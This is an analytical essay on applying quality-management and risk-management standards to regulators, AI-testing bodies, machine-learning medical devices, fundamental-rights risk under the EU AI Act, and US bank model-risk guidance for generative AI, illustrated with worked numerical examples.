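ISO has adapted ISO 9001 for two other kinds of public body. ISO 18091:2019 gives local governments guidance on applying ISO 9001 and leaves its requirements unchanged. ISO confirmed the guidance in 2024 after a review. ISO uses the term "customers/citizens", which covers people in two different roles. A driver who gets a parking ticket is, in a sense, receiving a service, but is also one of the citizens on whose behalf the town enforces its parking rules. The guidance adds a self-assessment tool and describes "citizen observatories", through which residents can hold their local government to account.

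The version for electoral bodies, ISO/TS 54001:2019, goes further by adding requirements, including training for poll workers and a minimum set of records. It uses the term "electoral clients" for customers, who include voters, candidates and political parties. It replaced a 2014 specification, ISO/TS 17582, and ISO has since confirmed the 2019 version.

ISO (2019) also replaced the aim of customer satisfaction with increasing the "trust and confidence" of citizens, candidates and parties. This is sensible because every election disappoints the losing side. Trust would be a poor measure by itself, since voters may trust a rigged count, but under the specification electoral bodies should also show that they can deliver reliable, transparent, free and fair results. National law largely determines what they must do in practice, so an electoral body could run an election efficiently under a law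 that unfairly excludes some voters. The Green Book has a similar limit, as it is a standard for judging how agencies carry out policy, not the policy itself.

Both documents are based on the 2015 edition of ISO 9001, which ISO has now replaced. According to DNV, a certification company, certificates for the 2015 edition will not be valid after 30 September 2029. ISO has less than three years to update both documents if public bodies are to keep using them alongside a valid certificate.

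### Do these systems improve decisions?

WHO rates medicines regulators with a benchmarking tool that includes one indicator for quality management systems. Results from low- and middle-income countries indicate that most regulators there need to set up such a system or improve the one they have. This is a reason to offer them help, but it does not establish that regulators with better systems make better decisions.

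WHO's *Implementing quality management systems in national regulatory authorities* collects examples from regulators that already have such systems. The examples should be useful to a regulator that needs a model procedure, but they are weak evidence that the systems help. Regulators volunteered them, and one that did years of paperwork for little gain would be less likely to volunteer. A better test would compare similar regulators before and after they adopted a system, counting how many of their decisions later turned out to be wrong.

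The main argument for these systems is consistency. Without written procedures, the outcome of an application may depend on which official handles it, and knowledge is lost when that official retires. WHO also hopes that common practices will help regulators rely on each other's work. A small country that accepts its neighbour's factory inspections can spend its own budget on something else. Records can also help a regulator resist pressure from a minister or a company. The IAEA recommends that the law protect regulators from interference, and lists documenting and publishing decisions with their technical justification among the ways to do so.

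Critics object that quality-management systems record whether staff followed procedure but don't test their judgement. Two reviewers of the same heart drug might both complete the checklist, consult a colleague and sign the form, but one might recommend approval and the other refusal. At least one of them is probably wrong, yet an auditor who checks the files against the procedure will find no fault with either.

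This is a serious weakness, but a regulator can reduce it by having two separate teams review a sample of applications, without either knowing what the other decided, and investigating the cases where they disagree. Reviewing every application twice would cost a lot, but reviewing one in 20 twice would cost much less. This would still miss errors that both teams make, so the regulator also needs to follow what happens to patients afterwards.

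Quality management can also divert staff from serving the public, so WHO warns regulators to keep their systems simple. Simplicity matters most for small regulators, where the person who writes the procedures may also be the only one who can assess a vaccine.

### Bodies that oversee AI

The EU's AI Act treats private assessors and public authorities differently. Member states designate assessors, called notified bodies, to check certain high-risk AI systems. Article 31 sets requirements for these bodies' organisation, quality management, resources and processes. They must also be independent of the companies they assess and keep enough expertise in-house to judge any work they contract out.

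Article 70 requires the national authorities that enforce the Act to be independent and impartial, and requires member states to give them adequate money, equipment and staff. The staff must have expertise in subjects including AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and safety. The article does not require the authorities to have a quality management system like the one the Act requires of notified bodies.

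A reasonable argument for the difference is that notified bodies earn fees from the companies they assess, which gives them a motive to be lenient, whereas public authorities answer to courts and parliaments. But Regulator A was also a public authority, and more staff would not have changed what it chose to measure. An AI authority that counted closed cases could make the same mistake even with excellent staff.

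Other public bodies test AI models themselves. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models and can evaluate them. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also test advanced models, largely through voluntary cooperation with developers. The most relevant general standard for this work is ISO/IEC 17025, which covers the competence of testing and calibration laboratories. WHO suggests it as a supplement to its guidance for medicines laboratories. CAISI is part of NIST, which accredits other laboratories to ISO/IEC 17025, but this does not by itself bring CAISI's own tests under the standard.

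ISO/IEC 17025 deals more directly with the quality of results than ISO 9001 does. A laboratory has to show that its methods suit their purpose, that its staff are competent and impartial, and that it understands the uncertainty in its measurements. Suppose a laboratory gives an AI model 40 hacking tasks and the model completes 12, or 30%. If the tasks are a random sample of the kind that matters, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 16% to 44%, so a laboratory that reported only "30%" would be hiding substantial uncertainty.

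Much of the uncertainty in AI testing is hard to calculate. A medicines laboratory can check its equipment against a sample of known purity, but AI testers have no reference model whose true hacking ability is known. The same model might also complete more tasks with better instructions or more time. A good laboratory would record the model version, the instructions, the tools and the number of attempts, so that others could repeat the test. Its result would still describe only what the model did under those conditions, and somebody else would have to decide what level of ability is too dangerous.

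## Medical-device risk management extended to machine learning and fundamental rights

Makers of medical devices must decide how much risk is acceptable before they finish a design, and ISO 14971 sets out how. The standard grew out of a European text that dealt only with analysing risks. Since 2000 it has covered the whole process, from planning a device to monitoring it in use. The current edition, ISO's *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), requires makers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but lets them choose the level. It does not apply to business risk.

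ISO suggests that makers of products other than medical devices could use the standard as guidance. Committees have since extended it to medical devices that use machine learning, which has gone fairly smoothly, and to AI's effects on fundamental rights, which is proving harder.

### From hazard to harm

ISO 14971 distinguishes hazards, hazardous situations and harms. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as the electric current in a heart monitor. A hazardous situation is a circumstance in which people, property or the environment are exposed to the hazard, as when a cracked cable leaves a live wire within a patient's reach. The harm is the resulting injury, which might be a small burn or a stopped heart. Makers should assess these two injuries separately, because a frequent mild harm can be a bigger risk than a severe but very rare one.

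The process begins with a plan that includes the criteria for acceptable risk. The maker then describes the device's intended use and any misuse it can reasonably foresee, lists the hazards, and estimates the probability and severity of each harm. It can split the probability of harm (P) into the probability that the hazardous situation arises (P1) and the probability that the situation then leads to harm (P2):

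P = P1 × P2

*Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, a paper by van Vroonhoven, the head of the standard's working group, describes the split between P1 and P2 as helpful but not mandatory. O'Leary, a practitioner, argues in the online discussion *Probability of Occurrence* (Bills and O'Leary, 2023) that the split is useful for teaching but that nobody should use it in practice. This objection is fair for a device with no track record, where both numbers would be guesses, but weaker for a model that its maker can test on thousands of old scans.

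If a risk is too high, the maker has to reduce it, and the standard ranks the ways to do so. The best is to remove the danger through design, for example by building equipment so that nobody can touch its live parts. The next best is a protective measure, such as a lead screen or an alarm. Warnings, instructions and training come last because they work only if people follow them.

The maker then estimates the residual risk, which is the risk that remains. If it is still too high and further reduction isn't practicable, the maker can try to show that the medical benefits outweigh it. If they don't, the maker has to change the device, restrict its use or abandon it. The maker also has to consider all the residual risks together, because many small ones can add up to a large one. Users must be told about any significant residual risks.

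Risk management continues after the device goes on sale. Van Vroonhoven stresses that makers must collect information from users, suppliers and similar products instead of waiting for complaints. If they find a new hazard, or a known risk proves worse than they thought, they have to reopen the analysis.

### A model that misses tumours

Suppose a company sells a model that looks for tumours in breast X-rays, and a radiologist also checks every scan. In tests, the model misses 1 tumour in 200. The radiologist also misses 1 in 10 of those tumours.

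*Risk-based evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices* classifies a missed case in cancer screening as a hazardous situation rather than a harm, because the harm depends on what happens next. A simple example assumes that every tumour missed by both the model and the radiologist grows until it is harder to treat. P1, the probability that the model misses a tumour, is then 1/200, and P2, the probability that a miss leads to harm, is 1/10. Out of 100,000 patients with a tumour, the model misses 500, and 50 of those are harmed, or 1 in 2,000 of all patients with a tumour.

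The company has to measure P2 on the tumours that the model missed. A radiologist who misses 1 tumour in 10 overall may miss a much larger share of these, because faint tumours are hard for both the model and the radiologist to detect. If the radiologist overlooks 4 in 10 of them, the risk is 1 in 500.

The order of preference for risk controls also works less well for machine learning than for an electrical hazard such as a live wire. No known design guarantees that a model trained on scans will never miss a tumour, so the company has to rely mostly on protective measures, such as sending doubtful scans to a second radiologist, and on warnings.

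Now suppose the model misses 4 in 1,000 tumours in fatty breast tissue but 14 in 1,000 in dense tissue, which hides tumours. In the company's tests, 10% of the patients with tumours had dense tissue, which gives the average of 5 in 1,000, or 1 in 200. A hospital that uses the model then starts inviting younger women, who are more likely to have dense tissue. Soon 60% of its patients with tumours have dense tissue, and the model misses 10 tumours in 1,000, or 1 in 100. If the radiologist still catches nine in ten of those misses, 1 in 1,000 patients with tumours is harmed, twice as many as before, although nobody has altered the device.

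The hospital might not notice the extra misses. If it sees 400 patients with tumours a year, the expected number of misses rises from two to four, which could easily be chance. The company might have results for 10,000 tumours from 25 similar hospitals, but if the patient mix has changed at only one of them, the expected total rises from 50 to 52. The company would do better to track the share of scans that show dense tissue at each hospital, which would reveal the change before any misses were counted.

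### Guidance for machine learning

In 2023, the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), an American standards body, and the British Standards Institution (BSI) jointly published the first detailed guidance on applying ISO 14971 to such devices, as AAMI TIR34971 and BS/AAMI 34971. It was based on a 2022 report, which TechNation describes as the first AI-related guidance that the FDA recognised as appropriate for meeting its device requirements. AAMI and BSI planned to take the guide to ISO (Barbella, 2023), and ISO published an international successor, ISO/TS 24971-2, in June 2026 (ISO, 2026).

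Both guides supplement ISO 14971 and leave its process and requirements unchanged, so a company can use them without rebuilding its existing system. They add a long list of things to look for.

Many of the additions concern data. BSI's *Application of BS EN ISO 14971 to machine learning in artificial intelligence* (2023) describes software that learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow that was often in the background of the wolf pictures. A tumour model could make a similar mistake if most of its cancer scans came from one hospital's machine. To catch such errors, the final draft of the successor, ISO (2026), recommends a risk team that includes people who understand machine learning, software testing, how clinicians will use the device and what the data mean in clinical practice.

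ISO defines bias as a systematic difference in how a system treats some people or groups compared with others. In the tumour example, if radiologists catch the same share of misses in both groups, 1 in 2,500 patients with fatty tissue is harmed, compared with about 1 in 700 with dense tissue. The average of 1 in 2,000 may meet the company's criterion even though the risk is far higher for patients with dense tissue. ISO 14971 already allows a maker to consider the groups separately, and the new guidance makes the need to do so harder to overlook.

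Over-reliance affects P2. If radiologists come to trust a good model and check its results less carefully, they may fail to catch 1 in 5 of its misses instead of 1 in 10, which doubles the harm even though the model and the patients are the same. The standards organisation NSF notes in its review of the ISO guidance, *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), that the guidance lists "overtrust" among the hazards to consider. The guidance also includes a six-level scale of autonomy, from manual support to full autonomy with continuous learning. If a tumour model worked alone, no radiologist would be there to catch its misses, and the risk would rise from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 200.

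Systems that keep learning raise a further problem, because test results describe the model as it was when tested. The ISO guidance distinguishes retraining a model at planned intervals from letting it learn from each new patient. Where monitoring matters for safety, according to NSF, manufacturers should now state in their plans what triggers retraining, how often they check for declining performance, and when they would return to an earlier version.

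However, NSF finds that the guidance identifies risks for makers to consider but rarely explains how to measure them or how much concern they warrant. For instance, it mentions thresholds for detecting a decline in performance but doesn't develop any. The company in the example would learn to watch for changes in its patients, but would still have to work out how many dense scans or missed tumours should set off an alarm.

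The ISO guidance also excludes devices that use large language models or other generative AI. The summary of an earlier draft, which ISO (2025) released in August of that year, contained no such exclusion. NSF calls the boundary leaky because language models are also machine-learning models. A hospital might use a language model to read doctors' notes and output only "urgent" or "not urgent", a task much like an ordinary classifier's. ISO still had some reason for caution, because its process starts from an intended use, and Ziosi and colleagues find that methods for anticipating the misuse of general-purpose models remain immature.

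### Updates and inspections in the United States

If the tumour company discovers the problem with dense tissue, it will probably want to retrain its model. In the United States, a maker normally needs the FDA's permission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A company that retrained its model every year might have to apply every year, and hospitals would keep using the worse version until the FDA gave permission.

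Congress provided an alternative in December 2022, when it added a section on predetermined change control plans to the law on medical devices, as FDA's *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024) explains. The maker submits a plan for future changes along with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the maker can make those changes without applying again. The current guidance for AI, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan have three parts. For the tumour model, they might look like this:

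- **Description of the changes:** The company will retrain the model once a year on scans from additional hospitals. It will not add new uses.
- **Method:** It will test each version on scans that it kept out of the training data. It will release a version only if it misses no more than 1 tumour in 200 overall and 1 in 100 in dense tissue.
- **Impact assessment:** Retraining should help patients with dense tissue but could make the model worse for others. The company explains how its tests would reveal this.

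Jha notes in *Understanding the FDA's New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* that changes outside the plan still need FDA review. If the company wanted to sell the model for use without a radiologist, it would have to apply again. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) write in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance also covers labelling and when a change still requires a new application.

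Another advantage of these plans is that the company must commit to a pass mark before it sees the results. ISO recommends the same for acceptance criteria, because test results could otherwise influence where a maker sets them. But the FDA approves a method and does not check each new version, so if the test scans no longer resemble the hospitals' patients, one bad version after another could pass.

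A change control plan also covers only what the maker does to the device. It would let the company fix the dense-tissue problem faster, but it would not reveal that the hospital had begun to invite younger women. To find that out, the company needs a working system for collecting feedback, which is partly a matter of quality management.

The FDA's quality management regulation incorporating ISO 13485 took effect on 2 February 2026. The old regulation spelled out the requirements in full, whereas the new one refers to the ISO text and adds a few American provisions, according to NSF's *FDA QMSR* (2026). The FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026) describes the old and new requirements as substantially similar. Healthcare Packaging treats the change as more significant, reporting that device makers must now show how risk influences their decisions throughout the quality system,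 from choosing suppliers to monitoring devices after sale. For the tumour company, the suppliers might include the hospitals that provide its training scans.

Inspections have changed more clearly. FDA inspectors can now read a company's internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews, which the old rule exempted. They could therefore find out whether the tumour company's managers knew about the rise in misses and what they did about it. But staff who expect an inspector to read an audit may write it more cautiously. The FDA replies that makers already have to give these records to other regulators, which addresses the burden of paperwork but not the loss of candour. An ISO 13485 certificate does not exempt a maker from inspection.

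### A European draft that covers fundamental rights

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to manage risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are drafting a standard to help providers do this, *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228, 2026). A companion standard, EN 18286, covers providers' quality management systems.

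The draft is not yet in force. The committee finished a version in December 2025 and sent it to the European Commission with a revised scope, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), a trade-union publication. The formal enquiry, in which national standards bodies comment on the draft, began on 7 May 2026. Germany's public enquiry ran from 11 September to 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). Publication is planned for 30 March 2027, according to the draft's catalogue entry, iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*. If the EU then cites the standard in its Official Journal, it will become a harmonised standard, and the law will presume that providers who follow it meet the requirements it covers. For now, following the draft gives providers no such presumption, and the text may change.

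The draft keeps most of ISO 14971, sometimes almost word for word. Providers must set criteria for acceptable risk, analyse hazards, apply controls in order of preference, evaluate the remaining risk, and collect information after the system goes on sale. Like ISO 14971, the draft does not specify acceptable levels of risk. The committee has added a clause on testing and given more attention in the definitions to vulnerable groups, which include everyone under 18.

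The biggest change is to the definition of harm. In the text that iTeh Standards reproduces, harm includes "interference with fundamental rights" as well as injury to health. Damage to property or the environment counts only if it can affect someone's health or rights. Interference means impairing the protection a right provides, whether or not any loss results. For example, if a stranger reads someone's personal data without consent, this is harm under the draft even if the person never finds out.

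### Can a company score discrimination?

The draft still defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. The two need not be multiplied, although *Normalized risk-based evaluation of machine learning–based classification models* interprets ISO 14971 that way. The draft states that severity need not be a number, but many companies will want numbers because they make it easier to compare risks and show that a control has worked.

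Some harms to rights can be quantified quite well. Suppose 5,000 men and 5,000 equally qualified women apply for jobs, and the screening software shortlists 25% of the men but only 20% of the women. That is 250 fewer women than if the software had shortlisted them at the same rate as the men. If the provider retrains the software and the gap shrinks to one percentage point, the shortfall drops to 50. Nobody can tell which women lost out, but the harm can still be estimated, just as doctors estimate the risk of cancer from radiation even though they often can't tell which cancers it caused.

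A company can also try to estimate and reduce the probability of personal data leaks. The EU's data protection law already requires organisations to consider the likelihood and severity of risks to people's rights. Without any estimates, a company could declare that it respects privacy, and nobody could check whether its safeguards made a difference.

The method works less well when the interference is part of how the system works. In the tumour example, a radiologist can step in between the miss and the injury. If an employer secretly uses cameras to read its workers' emotions, the interference happens as soon as a camera records a worker, so no one can step in first. P1 and P2 are both close to 1, and the risk estimate depends almost entirely on how severe the interference is.

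Severity is hard to score because people do not agree on a common scale for different rights. Doctors broadly agree that death is worse than a broken arm, and a broken arm worse than a bruise. There is no similar agreement on whether exposing 10,000 people's shopping lists is worse than exposing one person's psychiatric records, so a company could get whichever answer it wanted by choosing the scores. If it gives each shopping list a score of 1 and the psychiatric records a score of 100, exposing the lists comes out 100 times worse. If it scores the records at 100,000 instead, exposing the records comes out ten times worse.

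Whether an interference with a right is lawful also depends on factors other than its probability and severity. The draft distinguishes qualified rights, with which the law permits interference under certain conditions, from absolute rights, such as the right not to be tortured, which nobody may infringe whatever the benefit. Privacy is usually a qualified right, so a police face-recognition search may be lawful with a court's permission but is illegal without it, even if it affects the same people in the same way. A provider still needs some estimate of how likely an infringement is, even for absolute rights, because it cannot eliminate every possible misuse of its system.

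The most sensible approach is probably to establish first which interferences with rights are unacceptable under the law, and then to use probability and severity to find problems and compare safeguards for the same right. The draft allows this, since it includes an annex on setting criteria for interferences with rights and lets providers describe severity in words.

But the provider still sets the criteria, and this is more worrying for rights than for medicine. A patient who might be harmed by a missed tumour also benefits from screening, so it makes sense to weigh the harm against the benefit. Hiring software saves the employer time, but the rejected applicant bears the harm. Device makers can also judge their products against similar ones and years of injury reports. Independent bodies usually review riskier devices before sale, whereas providers of hiring software generally assess their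 own compliance under the AI Act.

Consultation could help, since the draft's definitions describe it as useful for setting criteria and allow civil society groups to represent people whom a system might affect. A women's organisation might object if the provider proposed to accept any gap of less than two percentage points. It would have a good case, because EU equality law sets no percentage below which a disadvantage is allowed. An employer may have to justify even a small gap, and showing that the gap was within the limit in the provider's risk file would not be enough.

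## Bank model-risk guidance and generative AI

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, estimate future losses and spot suspicious payments. A faulty model can repeat one mistake across thousands of accounts before anyone notices. In April 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, jointly issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* to help banks prevent such errors. Bankers know it as SR 11-7, the number of the Federal Reserve's covering letter. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, adopted it in 2017.

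The guidance applied to all quantitative models, so banks that adopted machine learning already had a procedure for checking it. Moody's reports in *One inventory, one lifecycle* that many leading banks now govern AI by adding controls to their existing model-risk practices. Moody's advises banks on this subject and favours the approach. In April 2026, however, the three agencies replaced the guidance and left generative AI out of the new version.

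### What the 2011 guidance asked for

The agencies defined a model as a quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into "quantitative estimates". The inputs could be qualitative, such as a loan officer's opinion of a borrower, but the output had to be quantitative. The guidance did not cover tools with other outputs, although the agencies advised banks in a footnote to control them rigorously too.

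Model risk came mainly from errors in a model or from a bank's misuse of a sound one, such as applying a model built on mortgages to student loans. To catch both problems, banks were to validate each model in three ways, summarised in the Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011).

Evaluating conceptual soundness means checking whether the model's design makes sense. A validator might ask why a model treats high debts as a warning sign, whether published research supports this, and whether the data include a recession. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the bank still uses the model as intended and whether its customers or markets have changed. Outcomes analysis compares the model's estimates with what happened. The agencies also wanted banks to review every model at least once a year.

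The guiding principle was "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. The agencies said it depends on incentives, competence and influence. Suppose a mortgage team builds a model that predicts few defaults, which lets the team lend more. The team has little reason to look for errors, and the agencies warned that users seldom question results that favour them. A reviewer whose pay doesn't depend on lending has a better incentive, but also needs the mathematical skill to find mistakes and the authority to make the team fix them.

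Effective challenge requires a reviewer to judge whether the model is any good. This goes further than the quality-management systems that regulators use, which mostly check whether staff followed a procedure.

### A default model that fails its test

Suppose a bank has 10,000 loans, and its model gives each one a 2% chance of default within a year. The bank should expect 200 defaults. If borrowers default independently of each other, the standard deviation, which measures how far the total typically strays from its average, is:

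√(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14

The total should therefore fall between about 173 and 227 in 19 years out of 20. The bank actually counts 260 defaults that year, more than four standard deviations above the forecast. A total that high would occur less than once in 10,000 years if the model were right. The model has failed its test, and the bank needs to adjust or rebuild it.

The result depends on borrowers defaulting independently, but in a recession many lose their jobs at once. If the underlying default rate varies from year to year with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, the standard deviation of the number of defaults rises from 14 to about 52. There would then be 260 or more defaults in about one year in eight. The validator has to work out whether the model's estimates for individual borrowers were wrong or whether it only left out the risks they share.

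Ignoring model risk can be very costly. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* traces the 2011 guidance to the 2008 financial crisis. Before the crisis, banks relied on models that underestimated how closely losses would move together under stress, and nobody challenged those models hard enough.

A model can also predict the total number of defaults correctly but misjudge which borrowers will default. If it predicts 200 defaults and 200 borrowers default, but 100 of them are among the 1,000 it rated safest, the bank should not use it to decide who gets a loan. This is one reason the Federal Reserve and OCC advised banks to apply a variety of tests. All of these tests, though, depend on knowing whether each borrower defaulted by the end of the year, which everyone can agree on.

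### A summary has no single outcome

Suppose a bank uses a language model to summarise complaints. A customer writes two pages about a $35 fee that the bank charged twice, three unreturned phone calls, and a rent payment that bounced as a result. One summary mentions the fee and the calls, and another mentions the fee and the rent. Which summary is better depends on whether the reader handles refunds or looks for customers in financial trouble, and no later event will show which one was correct.

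The bank can still test the model by having staff compare, say, 500 complaints with their summaries and count how many summaries leave out an important fact. If they find 10, the error rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 4%. But a stricter reader, who considers the bounced rent payment important, might find 25. The bank would also have to count different kinds of error separately, because a summary that invents a refund could do more harm than several that leave out a phone call.

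Language models also make the other parts of validation harder. A validator can read the formula in a simple default model and see that higher debts raise the estimated risk. A language model has billions of numerical settings, and nobody can read them to find out why it left out the rent payment. The model may also summarise the same complaint differently the next day, or change when its developer updates it. Checking the model before use therefore shows less about how it will behave six months later.

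The 2011 guidance probably never covered the complaint summariser, because the summariser produces text. The guidance would have covered a language model that read the same complaints and estimated each customer's chance of closing their account. The bank could test those estimates against which customers left. The same technology can be easy or hard to validate depending on the task, so a blanket exclusion of generative AI is rather crude, much like the exclusion in ISO's guidance on medical devices.

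### When the vendor will not disclose the model

Many banks buy AI from outside companies, which may refuse to reveal their code, training data or methods. The 2011 letter called for banks to validate bought models in the same way as those they built themselves. If a bank could not use an important validation tool, senior managers were to know about the limitation, and the bank had to compensate for it. It could adjust the model's output, restrict its use, or rely on other models as well.

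The Federal Reserve's 2026 *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* is similar for the models it covers. The agencies acknowledge that a vendor may withhold information but still consider it sound practice for a bank to understand the model's design, development data and performance, and to keep comparing its output with real outcomes.

The bank could test and control the complaint summariser without access to the vendor's confidential information. It could keep its 500 old complaints as a test set and run every new version of the model on them. If the number of summaries with an important omission rises from 10 to 25 after an update, with the same readers and the same rules, the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. The bank could also compare the model with a competitor's, keep each complaint next to its summary, and forbid staff to close a case based on the summary alone.

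However, such tests reveal only the kinds of failure that the sample contains, and they help only if the bank knows when the model has changed. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* explains that an existing vendor may add AI functions or change the underlying model without changing its contract with the bank. The article suggests contract terms that require the vendor to report material changes and incidents, allow audits, and settle who pays for errors. A large bank may be able to insist on such terms, but a small one buying a standard product has less bargaining power.

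The vendor may not know the answers, because many software companies build their products on another company's AI model. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* describes how a bank may depend on an AI developer it has no contract with. The bank remains accountable to its regulators if the product fails.

The agencies have also proposed replacing their 2023 general guidance on vendors. According to The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance*, they found that banks had read it as a set of fixed requirements and often applied heavy oversight regardless of the risk. The replacement would not be enforceable either, and on 13 November the agencies extended its comment period.

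### The replacement of April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the three agencies issued new guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13. The bulletin, OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), rescinds the 2011 guidance, a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models, a 2021 statement on models that detect money laundering, and the OCC's model-risk handbook for examiners. The OCC (2026) presented the change in its press release as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden.

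Banks had long complained about that burden. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that industry feedback and the OCC's own comments suggested the old guidance was applied more rigidly than intended, especially at small banks. The OCC had already promised in October 2025 not to criticise a community bank solely for how often or how broadly it validated its models, according to ABA Banking Journal's *OCC to ease examination, licensing requirements for community banks* (2025).

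The new guidance keeps effective challenge and the three parts of validation but describes them more briefly. It drops the annual review and lets banks choose how often to validate each model. Reviewers should still be independent enough to be objective, but the agencies now consider the rigour of the review more important than the reviewers' place in the organisation. This could spare banks some pointless reorganisation, but it could also make it easier for a mortgage team, for example, to choose a friendly reviewer.

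The definition of a model is also narrower. It covers only "complex" quantitative methods and excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. The agencies also redefined model risk, from the potential for "adverse consequences" to the potential for "adverse financial consequences". They do not specify whose finances, but most of their examples concern the bank's own losses, accounts and decisions. If a bank's mistake causes a customer to miss a rent payment, the new definition covers that harm less clearly, unless the mistake also costs the bank money.

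The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It may also be relevant to smaller banks that use many models, or unusually complex ones. The 2011 text had no size threshold, although it allowed small banks with few models to do much less.

The guidance has little legal force. The agencies write that it contains no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. In a footnote, they keep the power to act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. A bank could therefore skip validation without penalty unless doing so endangered the bank.

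Another footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that can act with little human involvement) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Other machine-learning models remain covered. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that banks must still manage the risks of the excluded systems under their general risk-management duties. The bank with the complaint summariser is therefore responsible for controlling it, but the guidance does not explain how.

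The agencies promised to issue a request for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned, and the agencies do not appear to have published it by early December. The FDIC has issued its own request, but according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, it is about how the agency examines banks' information technology, including their response to AI threats.

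### Frameworks that do cover generative AI

In February 2026, two months before the agencies left generative AI out of their guidance, the U.S. Treasury released a financial-sector profile of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework. The profile covers AI of all kinds. The Cyber Risk Institute, an industry body, developed it with more than 100 financial institutions.

The profile keeps NIST's structure and adds 230 control objectives, a figure that Taft's *AI in the Crosshairs* quotes from the partnership behind the profile. The objectives cover areas such as data, validation, vendors and consumer protection, according to Lowenstein's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*. A bank first fills in a questionnaire about how far it has adopted AI. The profile then sorts the controls by stage of adoption, as Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial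 Institutions* explains, so a bank trying out one chatbot need not start with all 230.

KPMG lists SR 11-7 among the profile's references, so the old guidance still influences how banks govern AI. But the profile is voluntary, and a long list of controls does not establish how many bad summaries are acceptable.

Regulators in other countries extended their own model-risk guidance instead. In the United Kingdom, the Prudential Regulation Authority's SS1/23 took effect in May 2024 for banks permitted to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Its definition of a model resembles the 2011 American definition but also allows qualitative output. A tool that summarises complaints can therefore count as a model, in which case the bank has to work out how to validate it.

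Guideline E-23, from Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, takes effect on 1 May 2027 and applies to insurers as well as banks. Its definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine-learning methods. The regulator expects institutions to match their controls to each model's risk, so a tool for drafting internal emails would need much less scrutiny than one that sets insurance premiums.

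In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed separate guidelines for AI, which would apply to all financial institutions and cover generative AI and AI agents. Each institution would keep an inventory of its AI uses and rate them by their potential impact, their complexity and how heavily the institution relies on them. Having separate guidelines avoids the need to decide whether a chatbot is a "model", but a bank may end up with two overlapping sets of procedures for one machine-learning system.

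US state bank regulators acted on AI before the federal agencies did. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that in September the state regulators' umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners to use when inspecting banks' use of AI. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks.

On 4 November, the OCC issued its own framework for examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026), whose title is the federal government's new term for AI. Its 16 components cover subjects such as permitted uses, human oversight, testing and vendors. The OCC says the framework creates no new requirements, and it does not expect banks to assess themselves against it.

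The OCC's framework draws on model-risk guidance but uses different criteria for risk. Under the 2011 guidance, complexity made a model riskier. The OCC now puts more emphasis on what a system is allowed to do, how much harm it could cause and whether anyone can reverse its actions. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), an agent that can start customer transactions may be riskier than a more sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The agent could be simple rule-based software, which is not a model under the April guidance.

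The OCC also addresses harm to customers more directly than the April guidance does. According to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"*, the framework identifies invented statements about fees, interest rates and account status as a possible source of customer harm and legal liability. Testing may include deliberately trying to make the system fail and using one language model to grade another. Grading by a model is cheap enough to cover every complaint, but the grader may make the same mistakes as the model it grades, so the bank would still need people to check a sample.

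Human review achieves little if the reviewer has no time to do it. An employee approving 600 summaries in a 7.5-hour day has 45 seconds for each, which is not enough to read a two-page complaint. The OCC wants reviewers to have the expertise, information, capacity and authority to reject or stop what the system does. These conditions are similar to those for effective challenge, but they apply to individual outputs as well as to the model.

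### Was it right to leave generative AI out?

The best reason for the exclusion is that the old tests do not suit generative AI. American Banker's article argues that SR 11-7 was written for deterministic statistical models, and that applying it rigidly to language models caused uncertainty and slowed careful adoption. Unsuitable tests can also mislead. If a bank had to produce an accuracy figure for its complaint summaries, its managers might trust that figure as much as a count of defaults.

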